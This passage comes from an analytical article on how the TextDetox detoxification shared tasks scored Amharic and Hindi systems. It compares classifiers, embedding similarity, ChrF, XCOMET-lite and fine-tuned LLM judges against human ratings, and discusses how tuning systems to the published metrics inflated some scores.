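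The held-back texts were ordinary posts, some toxic and some not, whereas a detoxified post is a toxic post with a few words changed. According to TextDetox, the Hindi training data came from a set of hostile posts and from HASOC, which also supplied the Hindi test sentences. A classifier trained on such data can do well by recognising the topics, names and tone that tend to go with abuse, all of which remain when a writer replaces an obscene word with "people". This explanation is a guess, but it fits the high test score and the poor result on rewrites. One way to test it would be to train the classifier on pairs of original and rewritten posts and see whether the problem disappears.

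The Duplicate baseline gives an estimate of the classifier's STA for unchanged text. Its SIM is 1, so its J is roughly its STA times its ChrF, and its ChrF must be close to that of the Delete baseline, which changes very little. This puts the STA of unchanged Hindi posts at about 0.05. The references score clearly higher, at 0.367, so the classifier does respond to detoxification in Hindi, but it detects only about a third of it.

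In Amharic, the same estimate for unchanged tweets is about 0.45, and the score of 0.467 for mkrisnai's near-copies supports it. The Amharic classifier therefore scores the tweets as nearly half non-toxic before any rewriting. This is a large part of why Duplicate does well on automatic J in Amharic and badly in Hindi.

The classifier's errors also affected how at least one team trained its system. For the nikita.sushko entry, described in *PAN 2024 Multilingual TextDetox*, Sushko (2024) ran the scoring models on the 400 example pairs for each language. The Hindi references averaged 0.36, which Sushko took to mean that only 36% of them were "actually non-toxic". Sushko then dropped every pair that scored below 0.6 on either toxicity or similarity, leaving 124 pairs in Hindi and 241 in Amharic. Most of the discarded Hindi pairs were probably fine, because the same two people wrote both these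 examples and the test references, which raters scored at 0.975.

Sushko later attributed the system's low automatic scores in Hindi to a lack of usable training data. Human raters, however, ranked the system third in Hindi with a score of 0.840, its second-best result in any language.

The classifier ranked the Amharic systems better than its low test F1 would suggest. Across all 18 systems, its scores correlate with the raters' toxicity scores at ρ = 0.81, compared with 0.66 in Hindi, where its test F1 was much higher. The Hindi correlation is lower partly because raters gave 15 of the 18 systems an STA above 0.85, which leaves little difference between them to rank. Even so, F1 on ordinary posts is a poor predictor of how well a classifier will rank rewrites.

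### What the embeddings got wrong

Automatic SIM uses embeddings to compare a rewrite with the toxic original, so every change lowers the score, including the change the task asks for. In Amharic, the Delete baseline scores 0.979 and the human references only 0.683. Raters gave Delete 1.000, so its high automatic score is justified, but they scored it only 0.01 above the references, compared with a gap of 0.30 in automatic SIM.

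The Amharic raters were probably lenient about meaning, but experts had also checked the references, so leniency doesn't explain this gap.

The Hindi embeddings have the opposite fault and miss losses of meaning that raters notice:

| Hindi | Embedding SIM | Raters' SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.814 | 0.990 |
| mT5 | 0.808 | 0.690 |
| erehulka | 0.806 | 0.700 |
| nlp_enjoyers | 0.804 | 0.800 |
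| VitalyProtasov | 0.713 | 0.940 |

The first four systems differ by 0.010 on one scale and by 0.300 on the other. Two systems can have the same mean similarity over 600 sentences even if one loses the meaning completely in a few sentences and the other changes the wording slightly in all of them.

The embeddings rank systems better than these cases suggest. In Amharic, their scores correlate with the raters' scores for meaning at ρ = 0.83. In Hindi, ρ is lower, at 0.66, mostly because of one system, VitalyProtasov, which is 17th by embeddings and second by raters. Without it, ρ is 0.89. The reason for this discrepancy is unclear without looking at the system's outputs. Its ChrF was the third highest in Hindi, so its wording was close to the references, and one would expect its embeddings to be close to the originals too.

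J multiplies its component scores, so when one of them exaggerates the gap between two systems, the exaggeration carries over in full to J, even if the ranking is correct. The embeddings and the raters both rank erehulka above ZhongyuLuo, but erehulka's score is 46% higher by the embeddings (0.971 against 0.665), compared with 12% higher by the raters (1.000 against 0.890).

### What ChrF got wrong

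ChrF measures overlap with one person's rewrite, so a good rewrite that uses different words scores lower. Suppose a second Amharic lecturer had rewritten all the test tweets as well as the first did, with the same classifier and embedding scores, but in different words. If the overlap between the two lecturers' rewrites were 0.27, the same as mT5's score, the second lecturer's automatic J would be about 0.893 × 0.683 × 0.27 = 0.16, which is lower than the 0.217 for leaving the tweets unchanged.

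The Amharic script may make this worse. Each character stands for a consonant and its vowel, so changing the vowel in a word ending changes the whole character. Several characters also share a sound, and writers often spell the same word differently. ChrF counts all these differences as mismatches.

Translating a text into another language and back changes wording throughout, including in the parts that were never toxic. The two systems that did this have very low ChrF scores in both languages, ranking 16th and 17th of 18 in Amharic and 16th and last in Hindi. Amharic raters nevertheless found them about as fluent as the other good systems, with scores of 0.930 and 0.920. The correlation (ρ) between ChrF and the raters' fluency scores is 0.54 across all 18 Amharic systems and 0.81 without these two.

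ChrF also duplicates the embedding score. In Amharic, the two rank the systems almost identically (ρ = 0.95). The embedding score rewards closeness to the original directly, and ChrF rewards it because the reference writers kept most of the original's words and made almost half of their edits by deletion. Automatic J in Amharic therefore roughly multiplies toxicity removal by closeness to the original twice, which doubly penalizes systems that rewrite thoroughly.

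Differences between automatic and human rankings matter when conclusions rest on automatic scores alone. In their dataset paper, Dementieva and colleagues compare a GPT-4 prompt containing a few examples with one that first has the model describe the kind of toxicity. The second prompt did better on average and removed more toxicity according to the classifier, but in Amharic it lowered automatic J from 0.205 to 0.166. The first prompt's scores match those of mkrisnai to three decimals in all nine languages, so the outputs are presumably the same, although the overview attributes mkrisnai's to GPT-3.5. Amharic raters found mkrisnai's outputs barely less offensive than the originals. The second prompt may therefore have scored lower in Amharic because it removed more toxicity, as the task requires, but no raters have judged its outputs, so this is only a suspicion.

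Dementieva and colleagues also found that Delete had the highest automatic J of all the methods they tried in Amharic, including GPT-4. They suggest this is because detoxification in Amharic relies heavily on paraphrasing, which the other methods did badly. But when they analysed the Amharic references, they found as much deletion as rephrasing. J also counts closeness to the original twice, so it would favour Delete in any case.

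### Leaving out one measure at a time

The published averages allow a simple check on which measure does the damage. Multiplying only two of the three averages for each system gives a new automatic ranking to compare with human J:

| Automatic score | ρ in Amharic | ρ in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Published J | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Without the classifier | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Without the embeddings | 0.62 | 0.51 |
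| Without ChrF | 0.83 | 0.03 |

In Amharic, dropping ChrF brings the automatic ranking much closer to the human ranking and moves ZhongyuLuo from 16th to seventh. The classifier is the most useful of the three metrics in Amharic but contributes almost nothing in Hindi, where dropping ChrF removes the agreement between the two rankings.

The Hindi result looks odd because half of the Hindi systems had a perfect human fluency score (FL), which left hardly any variation to measure. ChrF was useful because it correlated with the raters' scores for meaning (ρ = 0.87) more strongly than the embeddings did. For example, the classifier gave team cake 0.771 for toxicity removal in Hindi, by far the highest score, but raters thought it kept the meaning of only 36% of sentences. With only the classifier and the embeddings, it would have ranked second. Its ChrF of 0.310 lowered it to 15th, near the 17th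 place that raters gave it.

The same measure therefore made the ranking worse in one language and kept it from being much worse in the other. These correlations are over 18 systems, so one or two unusual entries can change them considerably, as ZhongyuLuo does. They are still a strong argument against using a metric in a new language without checking it against human scores, and against assuming that a fix that works in Amharic will also work in Hindi.

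### Optimising against the metric

All these faults would exist even if no team had seen the metrics. But the organisers published the scoring script and the classifier, and kept the automatic leaderboard open throughout. Dementieva and colleagues write that some teams tuned their systems to the metrics, possibly to the point of overfitting.

SmurfCat's paper describes how this can be done. The team used LaBSE and the organisers' toxicity classifier, the same two models that computed SIM and STA, at three stages:

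- It translated 19,700 English training pairs into each of the other eight languages and kept those that the two models approved. Only 1,323 pairs survived in Amharic and 4,844 in Hindi, against 7,555 in Spanish.
- For each test sentence, the system generated ten rewrites, narrowed them to the five likeliest and submitted the one with the highest product of similarity and non-toxicity.
- The team then trained the model further on the toxic test sentences themselves. The rewrite with the highest product served as the good example and the others as bad ones. This technique, called ORPO, makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer.

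The third stage, which used no human references from the test set, raised average automatic J only from 0.515 to 0.523, and Amharic J from 0.374 to 0.378. Rykov and colleagues don't report how much choosing among five rewrites added.

Choosing the candidate with the highest classifier score inflates that score, even when nobody intends it. Suppose five rewrites are equally good and the classifier's errors on them are random. The highest-scoring rewrite is the one with the largest error in its favor, and its score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above its true value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, that score is about 0.12 too high. Human raters don't share the classifier's errors, so the gain disappears when they judge the same text.

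The Amharic scores fit this pattern closely. SmurfCat had the highest classifier STA, 0.900, but raters gave it 0.768, putting it in 11th place. It is the only one of the 18 Amharic systems that the classifier scored higher than the raters did. If the share of rewrites that improved is estimated as 2*s* − 1 for an STA of *s*, raters saw an improvement in about 54% of SmurfCat's rewrites, compared with 75% of ZhongyuLuo's. Without SmurfCat, ρ between the classifier's and the raters' toxicity scores in Amharic rises from 0.81 to 0.91, so the classifier ranked systems well by how much toxicity they removed when they had not been selected with its help.

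The effect doesn't appear in every language. On toxicity in German, the classifier ranked SmurfCat second and raters ranked it 12th, but in Hindi both ranked it second. SmurfCat dropped in the Hindi ranking because its outputs lost meaning, so tuning to the classifier can't be the direct cause, although a system rewarded for satisfying an overly strict classifier might well cut too much. In Ukrainian, raters put it first overall with a J of 0.840, more than 0.1 ahead of the next system. SmurfCat was a strong system, but its automatic scores overstated its lead in some languages, and those scores alone didn't show which ones.

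## Can better metrics or LLM judges replace raters?

After 2024, the TextDetox researchers revised all three automatic measures and trained a language model to answer the raters' questions. TextDetox 2025 ranked its systems by both methods. No raters scored the 2025 outputs, so the evidence on whether either method works comes from the 2024 ratings and a few related studies.

### The revised metrics

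Each revised measure uses the toxic original, the system's output and the human reference, while the 2024 measures used only one or two of these texts.

The organisers replaced ChrF with XCOMET-lite as the fluency metric. XCOMET is a neural network that predicts how people would score a machine translation, given the source text and a reference translation. XCOMET-lite is a compressed version, which Protasov and colleagues report keeps over 95% of the full model's performance with 60% less computation. Its developers did not train it for detoxification, where the source and the output are in the same language.

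Content similarity is now a weighted sum of two cosines:

SIM = 0.4 × cos(original, output) + 0.6 × cos(output, reference)

The second term is meant to reward good rewrites that move away from the toxic wording. In Amharic, the original tweets and the lecturers' reference rewrites have an average cosine similarity of 0.683. The references therefore score 0.4 × 0.683 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.873, and unchanged tweets score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.683 = 0.810. Both figures match the results Dementieva and colleagues published in 2025. The references now score slightly higher than unchanged tweets, whereas in 2024 they scored 0.32 lower.

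The new toxicity score compares the classifier's probabilities that the original, the reference and the output are neutral. An output scores 0 if its probability is lower than the original's, and 1 if it is at least as high as the reference's. For example, if the classifier gives a Hindi original 0.05, the reference 0.35 and the output 0.40, the output now scores 1, but would have scored 0.40 in 2024. A classifier that gives every Hindi text too low a probability does less harm this way, because the reference's probability is equally affected.

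The published rules don't give a formula for outputs between these two limits, but unchanged text scored surprisingly well. Its average toxicity score was at least 0.516 in all 15 languages, with 0.539 in Hindi and 0.730 in Amharic. The Amharic score is probably high because a copied tweet gets full marks whenever the classifier wrongly rates the toxic original as more neutral than the lecturer's rewrite. If copies otherwise get about half marks, as the lowest scores suggest, this happened with nearly half of the Amharic tweets but fewer than a tenth of the Hindi posts.

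The revision also favours the references. They get a toxicity score of exactly 1 by rule, and 0.6 of their similarity score comes from comparing them with themselves. Dementieva and colleagues point out that no team beat the human references in 2025, unlike in 2024, but the new formulas make the references much harder to beat.

### The nine-language benchmark

Protasov and colleagues tested the old and new measures on the rated rewrites from 2024. All their correlations are at the sentence level.

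ChrF's correlations with human fluency ratings were near zero in five languages. XCOMET-lite and the largest XCOMET model did better, with moderate correlations in Amharic but only weak ones in Hindi.

In Amharic, Hindi and three other languages, plain similarity to the original still matched raters' judgements of meaning best, so the revised, weighted measure was no improvement. The organisers used it in 2025 anyway. Protasov and colleagues give the reference more weight because it is an example of good rewording. If they are right that raters favour the original wording, the ratings are a poor standard for choosing any measure of meaning, including the new one.

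For toxicity, the relative score beat the plain probability in every language except English. The 2024 joint score had the lowest correlation in all nine languages. The revised joint score had the highest in five languages, including Amharic and Hindi. In the other four, multiplying only XCOMET-lite and the new toxicity score gave a slightly higher correlation.

### Language models as judges

The same study tested six models as judges: GPT-4.1 mini and nano, DeepSeek-V3, a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3-70B, and CompassJudger, which was made for evaluation. The prompts contained questions much like the raters' and two or three examples, all in English.

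The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the human ratings, with a separate version for each criterion. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They trained the versions on the outputs of 14 systems and tested them on those of six others.

On toxicity, the language models did much better than the classifier. GPT-4.1 mini was strong in every language, and the tuned Llama had the highest correlation in five, including Amharic. On meaning, the weighted similarity score beat all six general models in both Amharic and Hindi, while the tuned Llama was at or near the top in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. On fluency, XCOMET-lite clearly beat the general models only in Amharic and Chinese, and Llama-3.3-70B was best in Hindi.

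In the charts of the 2025 overview, the highest correlations with human ratings in any language are roughly 0.6 for meaning and 0.7 for toxicity. Even the best judges therefore often disagree with the raters about individual rewrites.

The tuned model's test results may also be inflated. The researchers split the data by system, so the same 100 toxic sentences per language appear in both halves, and the model had already trained on each test sentence with other rewrites. Some systems also produced nearly identical output, as the mT5 baseline and nlp_enjoyers apparently did. If two such systems were split between the training and test halves, the model was partly tested on text it had trained on.

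Results can also change with the data. On the 2022 Russian toxicity ratings, a version of the new classifier score beat both language models tested. On the 2024 Russian ratings, nearly all the language models beat the classifier. Amharic and Hindi have only one set of ratings from TextDetox, so a judge that does best on that set may not do best on another.

### Why the fluency judges failed

Dementieva and colleagues also tried to tune judges for fluency. Of the 12,279 training labels, 11,295 (92%) were positive, meaning that the rewrite was at least as fluent as the original. The tuned models learned to label every rewrite positive, so they could not identify bad rewrites. The organisers gave up on tuning for fluency and kept XCOMET-lite on both leaderboards.

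Protasov and colleagues do report results for a tuned fluency judge, whose correlation was highest in English. A model that always gives the same answer can't correlate with anything, so the two accounts must describe different attempts.

The untuned models also did poorly, with correlations below 0.35 in every language. This is partly because their prompt showed a single text and asked whether it was natural and fluent, whereas the human raters compared the rewrite with the original. A model that followed the prompt correctly would answer "no" for a garbled rewrite of a garbled post, although the human label is 1. Showing the model both texts would have been a fairer test.

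### The ceiling effect in correlations

The other difficulty is that nearly all the human fluency scores are the same, especially in Hindi. Suppose a share p of the rewrites have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, and a metric gives every rewrite a different score. Even if the metric places every bad rewrite below every good one, Spearman's coefficient can only reach

ρ(max) = √(3p(1 − p))

The maximum correlation is below 1 because the metric ranks the good rewrites against each other, while raters give them all the same score. The maximum is 0.87 when half the rewrites are good and 0.47 when 92% are good, as in the training labels.

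Half of the 18 Hindi systems had a perfect human FL score. If the other half averaged 0.95, then p is 0.975 and the maximum correlation is 0.27. A Hindi correlation of 0.20 would then be close to the best possible.

A more informative figure is the probability that a randomly chosen good rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. If this is A, then

ρ = (2A − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

A correlation of ρ = 0.20 corresponds to A = 0.87 when 97.5% of the rewrites are good, but only to A = 0.62 when half are. The same correlation can therefore come from a useful metric in Hindi and a nearly useless one elsewhere.

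This limit does not apply to a judge that answers in the same categories as the raters, since perfect agreement would give a correlation of 1. But the correlation still falls quickly when bad rewrites are rare. For example, a judge that rejects 80% of the bad rewrites and 5% of the good ones has a correlation of 0.76 with the raters if half the rewrites are bad, but 0.46 if only 2.5% are.

The ceiling may also explain why XCOMET-lite did better in Amharic than in Hindi. Protasov and colleagues suggest that the metric's underlying model was trained on too little Hindi and German text, but it was almost certainly trained on even less Amharic. Several Amharic systems produced badly garbled text, so there were more failures for the metric to detect. If about 80% of the Amharic rewrites passed, the ceiling is 0.69, more than twice the Hindi figure, so the correlations alone can't show which language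 XCOMET-lite handles better.

### A separate study of English and Hindi

Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, compared dozens of measures with human ratings of detoxified text in English and Hindi. The ratings came from an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (2024), which used five-point scales and, at least for its sentiment task, samples of only 50 sentences. These are some of the correlations for measures that don't use a reference:

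| Spearman's ρ with raters | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Toxicity, trained classifier | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Meaning, GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Meaning, embedding similarity | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Fluency, GPT-4 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall quality, GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Overall quality, older metrics combined | −0.18 | −0.19 |

The results resemble those of the nine-language benchmark. A large language model judges toxicity well, embeddings are about as good on meaning in Hindi, and no method judges fluency well. GPT-4 did much better on fluency in the study's sentiment task (0.39 in Hindi), so the low fluency values for detoxification may reflect another ceiling effect.

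Measures that compare the output with a reference generally did worse than those that compare it with the original. This is further evidence against giving the reference the larger weight in SIM.

TextDetox 2025 used a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B as its judge. In the table, the untuned model's toxicity scores were barely related to the raters', so the judge's ability seems to come mostly from the 2024 ratings it was trained on.

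Such findings depend heavily on which outputs are scored. In Hindi, a simple statistical measure of how much an output differed from its original had a correlation of 0.60 with the toxicity ratings. Some outputs came from fine-tuned models like those that had barely changed the Hindi text in the group's earlier work. In such a collection, almost any change is a sign of detoxification. The same measure would be much less useful for systems that all rewrite heavily.

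### Two leaderboards in 2025

The automatic leaderboard of TextDetox 2025 used the three revised metrics. On the other leaderboard, the tuned Llama judged toxicity and meaning, and XCOMET-lite again scored fluency. Some of the agreement between the two leaderboards therefore comes from their shared fluency score.

Dementieva and colleagues write that the judge scored 100 sentences per language, but the published figures suggest it scored all 600. Many of its scores for meaning, such as 0.997, are not multiples of 0.01, and all 42 meaning scores in the Amharic and Hindi tables are consistent with 600 sentences.

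The ranks below are among 20 systems, including the baselines. The mT0 baseline is the model SmurfCat developed in 2024. GemDetox is listed as ducanhhbtt.

| | Amharic, automatic J (rank) | Amharic, judge J (rank) | Hindi, automatic J (rank) | Hindi, judge J (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0 baseline | 0.491 (1, tied) | 0.639 (1) | 0.627 (4, tied) | 0.751 (6) |
| MetaDetox | 0.415 (12) | 0.626 (4) | 0.629 (3) | 0.785 (1) |
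| GemDetox | 0.446 (9) | 0.614 (6) | 0.619 (7, tied) | 0.762 (3) |
| Jiaozipi | 0.369 (16) | 0.579 (11) | 0.631 (2) | 0.701 (11, tied) |
| GPT-4 baseline | 0.412 (13) | 0.482 (15) | 0.605 (9) | 0.647 (15) |
| Delete | 0.461 (5, tied) | 0.499 (13) | 0.480 (18) | 0.566 (18) |
| Duplicate | 0.461 (5, tied) | 0.380 (18, tied) | 0.417 (20) | 0.432 (19) |
| Human references | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.841 | 0.807 |

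The two rankings correlate at ρ = 0.79 in Hindi and 0.56 in Amharic. Much of the Amharic disagreement is over unchanged text. Duplicate returns the tweets unchanged, and team SVATS's Amharic entry evidently did too, since it has the same scores as Duplicate on every measure. The revised metrics place both in a tie for fifth, ahead of GPT-4 and GemDetox. The judge ranked both near the bottom because it gave them an STA of 0.5 (neither text more toxic), as raters following their rules would. Without these two systems, the Amharic correlation is 0.80.

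On this point the judge is clearly better than the revised metrics. For systems that did change the text, new human ratings are needed to tell which leaderboard is more accurate.

The mT0 baseline did well in Amharic, but SmurfCat had trained the model further on the toxic sentences from the 2024 test, which the 2025 test reused. Two of the entries that scored about as well in Amharic, jellyproll and sky.Duan, also relied on this model.

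### GemDetox

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes a system built by fine-tuning Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The system had the highest average score on the automatic leaderboard in both the nine old languages and the six new ones, and it came first in German, Chinese and five of the new languages.

They report that GemDetox dropped to third place in both language groups under the judge. But the judge's ranking counts the human references as first, which the automatic ranking did not. Among the systems alone, GemDetox fell only from first to second, by margins of 0.014 in the old languages and 0.002 in the new ones. It rose from ninth to sixth in Amharic and from joint seventh to third in Hindi.

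For each toxic sentence, GemDetox generated three rewrites and submitted the one with the highest automatic J score. Dang and D'Elia calculated this score with "the available reference neutral sentence". If that included references for the test sentences, the system used information that is never available in real use. Selecting rewrites by their J score also inflates that score, so a small drop under a different judge is unsurprising.

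They also read a random sample of outputs, which raises a more serious problem. About 30% of the sampled Amharic outputs were ungrammatical or meaningless, yet the judge rated GemDetox as preserving the meaning of 96% of the Amharic tweets. Some ungrammatical sentences are still understandable, and it is unclear from the description whether an Amharic speaker checked the sample. Even so, the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the judge passed many nonsensical outputs.

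XCOMET-lite scored the same outputs 0.677 for fluency, compared with 0.760 for the untouched tweets, so it detected some damage. Dang and D'Elia describe its correlation with human judgements of fluency as near-perfect, but Protasov and colleagues found no correlation close to that in any language.

### Six languages without ratings

There were no human ratings in Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar or Hinglish to train the judge on or test it against. Using it in these languages assumes that what it learned from other languages transfers. This is plausible for Italian and French, which are close to Spanish, and perhaps for Hinglish, but much less so for Tatar. The judge did pass one basic check in all six languages, giving unchanged text 0.5 for toxicity and 1.0 for meaning.

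The Hebrew results are a reason for caution about relying on the judge. By its ratings, the human references kept the meaning of only 58% of the sentences, and 18 of the 20 systems did better. Eleven systems also beat the references on the joint score. Yet each reference was a model's draft that one person had edited and at least one other had checked for faithfulness to the original.

Dementieva and colleagues take such results as a sign that some systems now surpass human references in Hebrew and four other languages. The simpler explanation for Hebrew is that the judge wrongly scores rewording as a change of meaning. A few Hebrew speakers could settle the question by rating 100 of the references.

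Without that kind of check, large differences between the leaderboards are impossible to interpret. *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Farid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used only a prompt and GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. It ranked ninth in the new languages by the revised metrics and third by the judge. The paper presents the third place as evidence of robustness in unseen languages, but the judge's training ratings did not include those languages either.

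### Newer judges

The TextDetox researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 521 sentences that 15 people had each rated for toxicity from 1 to 7. On average, a judge's mean rating was within 0.16 points of the human mean, while two widely used toxicity classifiers averaged 0.82 and 1.03 points below it. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' error, but the choice of model mattered most.

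The sentences were apparently in English, and another model wrote them. They were also standalone sentences, so the study doesn't test whether a judge can tell that a rewrite has lost part of the original's meaning.

Studies of other languages are less encouraging. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that LLM judges' agreement with people on single items is often moderate or low, and that the best judge varies with the criterion. In one study it covers, GPT-4o and human annotators had a kappa of 0.42 on whether a text assumed someone's gender but only 0.03 on its quality. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, found 80% agreement between judges and people in Swahili but less than 60% in Yorùbá and Igbo.

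None of these studies tests a 2026 model on Amharic or Hindi rewrites. A current model might well judge them better than the tuned Llama does, but the English results are weak evidence of that. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis which found that fewer than 8% of papers using an LLM judge checked its ratings against human ratings.

### Cost, consistency and inherited errors

The practical case for an LLM judge is strong. In the 2025 test, 20 systems each rewrote 600 sentences in each of 15 languages, producing 180,000 rewrites. If three raters each answered three questions about every rewrite, they would have to give 1.62 million answers, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters can score the rewrites on a single graphics card.

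The judge also seems more consistent than the 2024 raters. In Hindi, jellyproll, sky.Duan and the mT0 baseline have identical automatic scores, so their outputs are probably the same. The judge gave them J scores between 0.747 and 0.759. In 2024, raters gave two nearly identical Hindi systems scores 0.065 apart.

But consistency only helps if the judge is right. A model trained on thousands of ratings can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. The 2024 raters were probably too lenient about meaning in Amharic, and the judge shows the same pattern, with a median meaning score of 0.995 in Amharic and 0.90 in Hindi. Scoring more sentences would not reduce this error, because the judge would repeat it on all of them.

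The judge also makes mistakes that the raters did not. The human references and the Delete baseline appeared in both years, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Raters, 2024 | Judge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic Delete, STA | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Amharic Delete, SIM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Amharic references, STA | 0.935 | 0.981 |
| Amharic references, SIM | 0.990 | 0.888 |
| Hindi references, STA | 0.975 | 0.993 |
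| Hindi references, SIM | 0.990 | 0.888 |

The judge agrees closely with the raters on text with a few words deleted. On the references, it marks 11% of sentences as losing meaning, while the raters marked 1%. In Amharic, 17 of the 20 systems, including the untouched tweets, score higher than the references on this measure. The judge may have learned to favor rewrites that stay close to the original, since these were nearly always labeled "yes" in the training data. If so, it has much the same weakness as the embeddings it was meant to improve on.

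A better judge may be hard to recognise with the existing ratings. If a new model rejected the Amharic rewrites that lenient raters had accepted, its correlation with the 2024 scores would fall, even if all its answers were correct.

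## Does a high score mean less harmful text?

Even a judge that reproduced the 2024 toxicity ratings perfectly would show only whether a rewrite was less offensive than the original, not whether it was still offensive or could hurt someone.

### Less toxic, not toxic and not harmful

J has only one factor for toxicity, but readers may draw three different conclusions from a high score. They may conclude that the rewrite is less toxic than the original, that it is free of toxicity, or that it does no harm to its readers or the person it is about. The first is a relative judgement, the second is an absolute one, and the third depends on those people as well as on the words.

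Human STA measures only improvement relative to the original text. If a system turned every vile insult into a mild one, it could score 1.000 while all its outputs were still insults. If the originals were harmless, equally harmless rewrites would score 0.5. A Human STA score therefore sets no upper or lower limit on the share of harmless outputs.

The automatic STA of 2024 is absolute, because the classifier receives only the output, but it is a probability rather than a degree of toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains this difference for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. A score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that a text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more severely toxic. The same should apply to the TextDetox classifier, which was trained on texts labelled only "toxic"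 or "neutral".

The revised, relative score from 2025 mostly matched the raters' judgments better than this plain probability did. But Protasov and colleagues tested both against votes on which of two texts was more offensive, a comparison that favours a relative measure. The plain probability might do better against ratings of how offensive each output is on its own.

In languages where crowd workers wrote the references, Dementieva and colleagues had workers check each one by answering "Is this text offensive?" They could have used the same question to rate the systems' outputs, which would have taken one more rating project per language.

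Neither the automatic nor the human J score measures harm. Jigsaw does define a toxic comment as one "likely to make people leave a discussion", which is an effect on people. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The same post can drive some readers away and hold the attention of others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

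Hartmann and colleagues also criticise Perspective for scoring text without information about its sender, target or conversation. The 2024 raters lacked this context too, so they could not tell whether a rude word came from a close friend or a stranger.

### The Amharic systems ranked by toxicity alone

The 18 Amharic systems rank very differently by human STA than by human J. The last column shows the share of votes in which annotators did not judge the rewrite less offensive than the original.

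| Amharic system | Human STA | Rank by STA | Rank by human J | Votes that saw no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 0.893 | 1 | 11 | 11–21% |
| Yekaterina29 | 0.891 | 2 | 12 | 11–22% |
| ZhongyuLuo | 0.875 | 3 | 1 | 13–25% |
| nlp_enjoyers | 0.863 | 4 | 4 | 14–27% |
| Backtranslation | 0.856 | 5 | 14 | 14–29% |
| Team Iron Autobots | 0.845 | 6 | 18 | 16–31% |
| SomethingAwful | 0.801 | 8 | 2 | 20–40% |
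| SmurfCat | 0.768 | 11 | 3 | 23–46% |
| Delete | 0.661 | 17 | 8 | 34–68% |
| mkrisnai | 0.515 | 18 | 15 | 49–97% |
| Human references | 0.935 | – | – | 7–13% |

The shares are ranges because a vote against the rewrite loses a whole point and a vote for "none" loses only half a point. SmurfCat lost an average of 0.232 points per vote. The share of votes for no improvement is 23% if all the lost points came from votes against the rewrite, and 46% if they all came from votes for "none". The true share is probably near the upper end, since few rewrites are likely to be more offensive than the original.

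Tweets that never seemed offensive explain only part of this, because the share for the human references is just 7–13%.

The same system did much better in English, where its human STA was 0.973, so raters found no improvement in only 3–5% of their votes. Fifteen of the 20 English systems scored above 0.94. The best Amharic score, 0.893, would have ranked above only the Delete baseline in English. The sentences and raters differed between the two languages, which may explain part of the gap. But the Amharic references scored only 0.035 below the English ones, while SmurfCat scored 0.205 lower in Amharic, so these differences are unlikely to explain most of it.

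With 100 sentences, the four leading systems are too close to rank. The gap between mT5 and SmurfCat is clearer, at about 2.4 to 3.9 standard errors, assuming independent samples.

A system's human J score is almost unrelated to how much toxicity it removed. Across the 18 systems, Spearman's ρ between human J and human STA is 0.03 in Amharic and 0.13 in Hindi. One reason is that systems that removed more toxicity tended to preserve less meaning. In Amharic, ρ between the raters' scores for the two is −0.59.

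A ranking by toxicity alone also rewards systems that destroy the message. Team Iron Autobots is sixth, although raters thought it kept the meaning of only 25 of the 100 tweets. One compromise is to set minimum scores for meaning and fluency, then rank the remaining systems by toxicity. With a minimum of 0.85 on both, 12 systems remain, led by ZhongyuLuo, nlp_enjoyers and SomethingAwful. With a minimum of 0.80, mT5 also qualifies and comes first. The minimum therefore affects which system wins, but setting one makes explicit how much loss of meaning and fluency is acceptable.

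### How a system that changes little can score well

An unchanged copy should get a human J of about 0.5, so removing all the toxicity can at most double its score. A system that made every tweet harmless but lost the meaning of half of them would therefore score no better than a copy.

Delete made only about 32 of the 100 Amharic tweets less offensive, but it finished eighth of 18 because it preserved the meaning of all of them and scored 0.950 for fluency. Backtranslation made about 71 less offensive but lost the meaning of 31, and finished 14th. A writer who wants help rewording a message might reasonably prefer Delete, while a moderator who wants to reduce abuse on a platform might prefer Backtranslation, or neither.

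A more extreme case is mkrisnai, which improved perhaps three in 100 Amharic tweets but scored 0.990 for meaning. It still ranked above gleb.shnshn, which improved about 61 in 100 but often wrote less fluent text. Lenient rating may have raised some Amharic meaning scores, but mkrisnai's is plausible because it hardly changed the text.

Averaging over languages hides this problem. mkrisnai came seventh in the overall human ranking, with an STA of 0.946 in English and 0.963 in Ukrainian. But it left nearly all the abuse in place in Amharic, so the overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a system for an Amharic platform.

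### What the test sentences leave out

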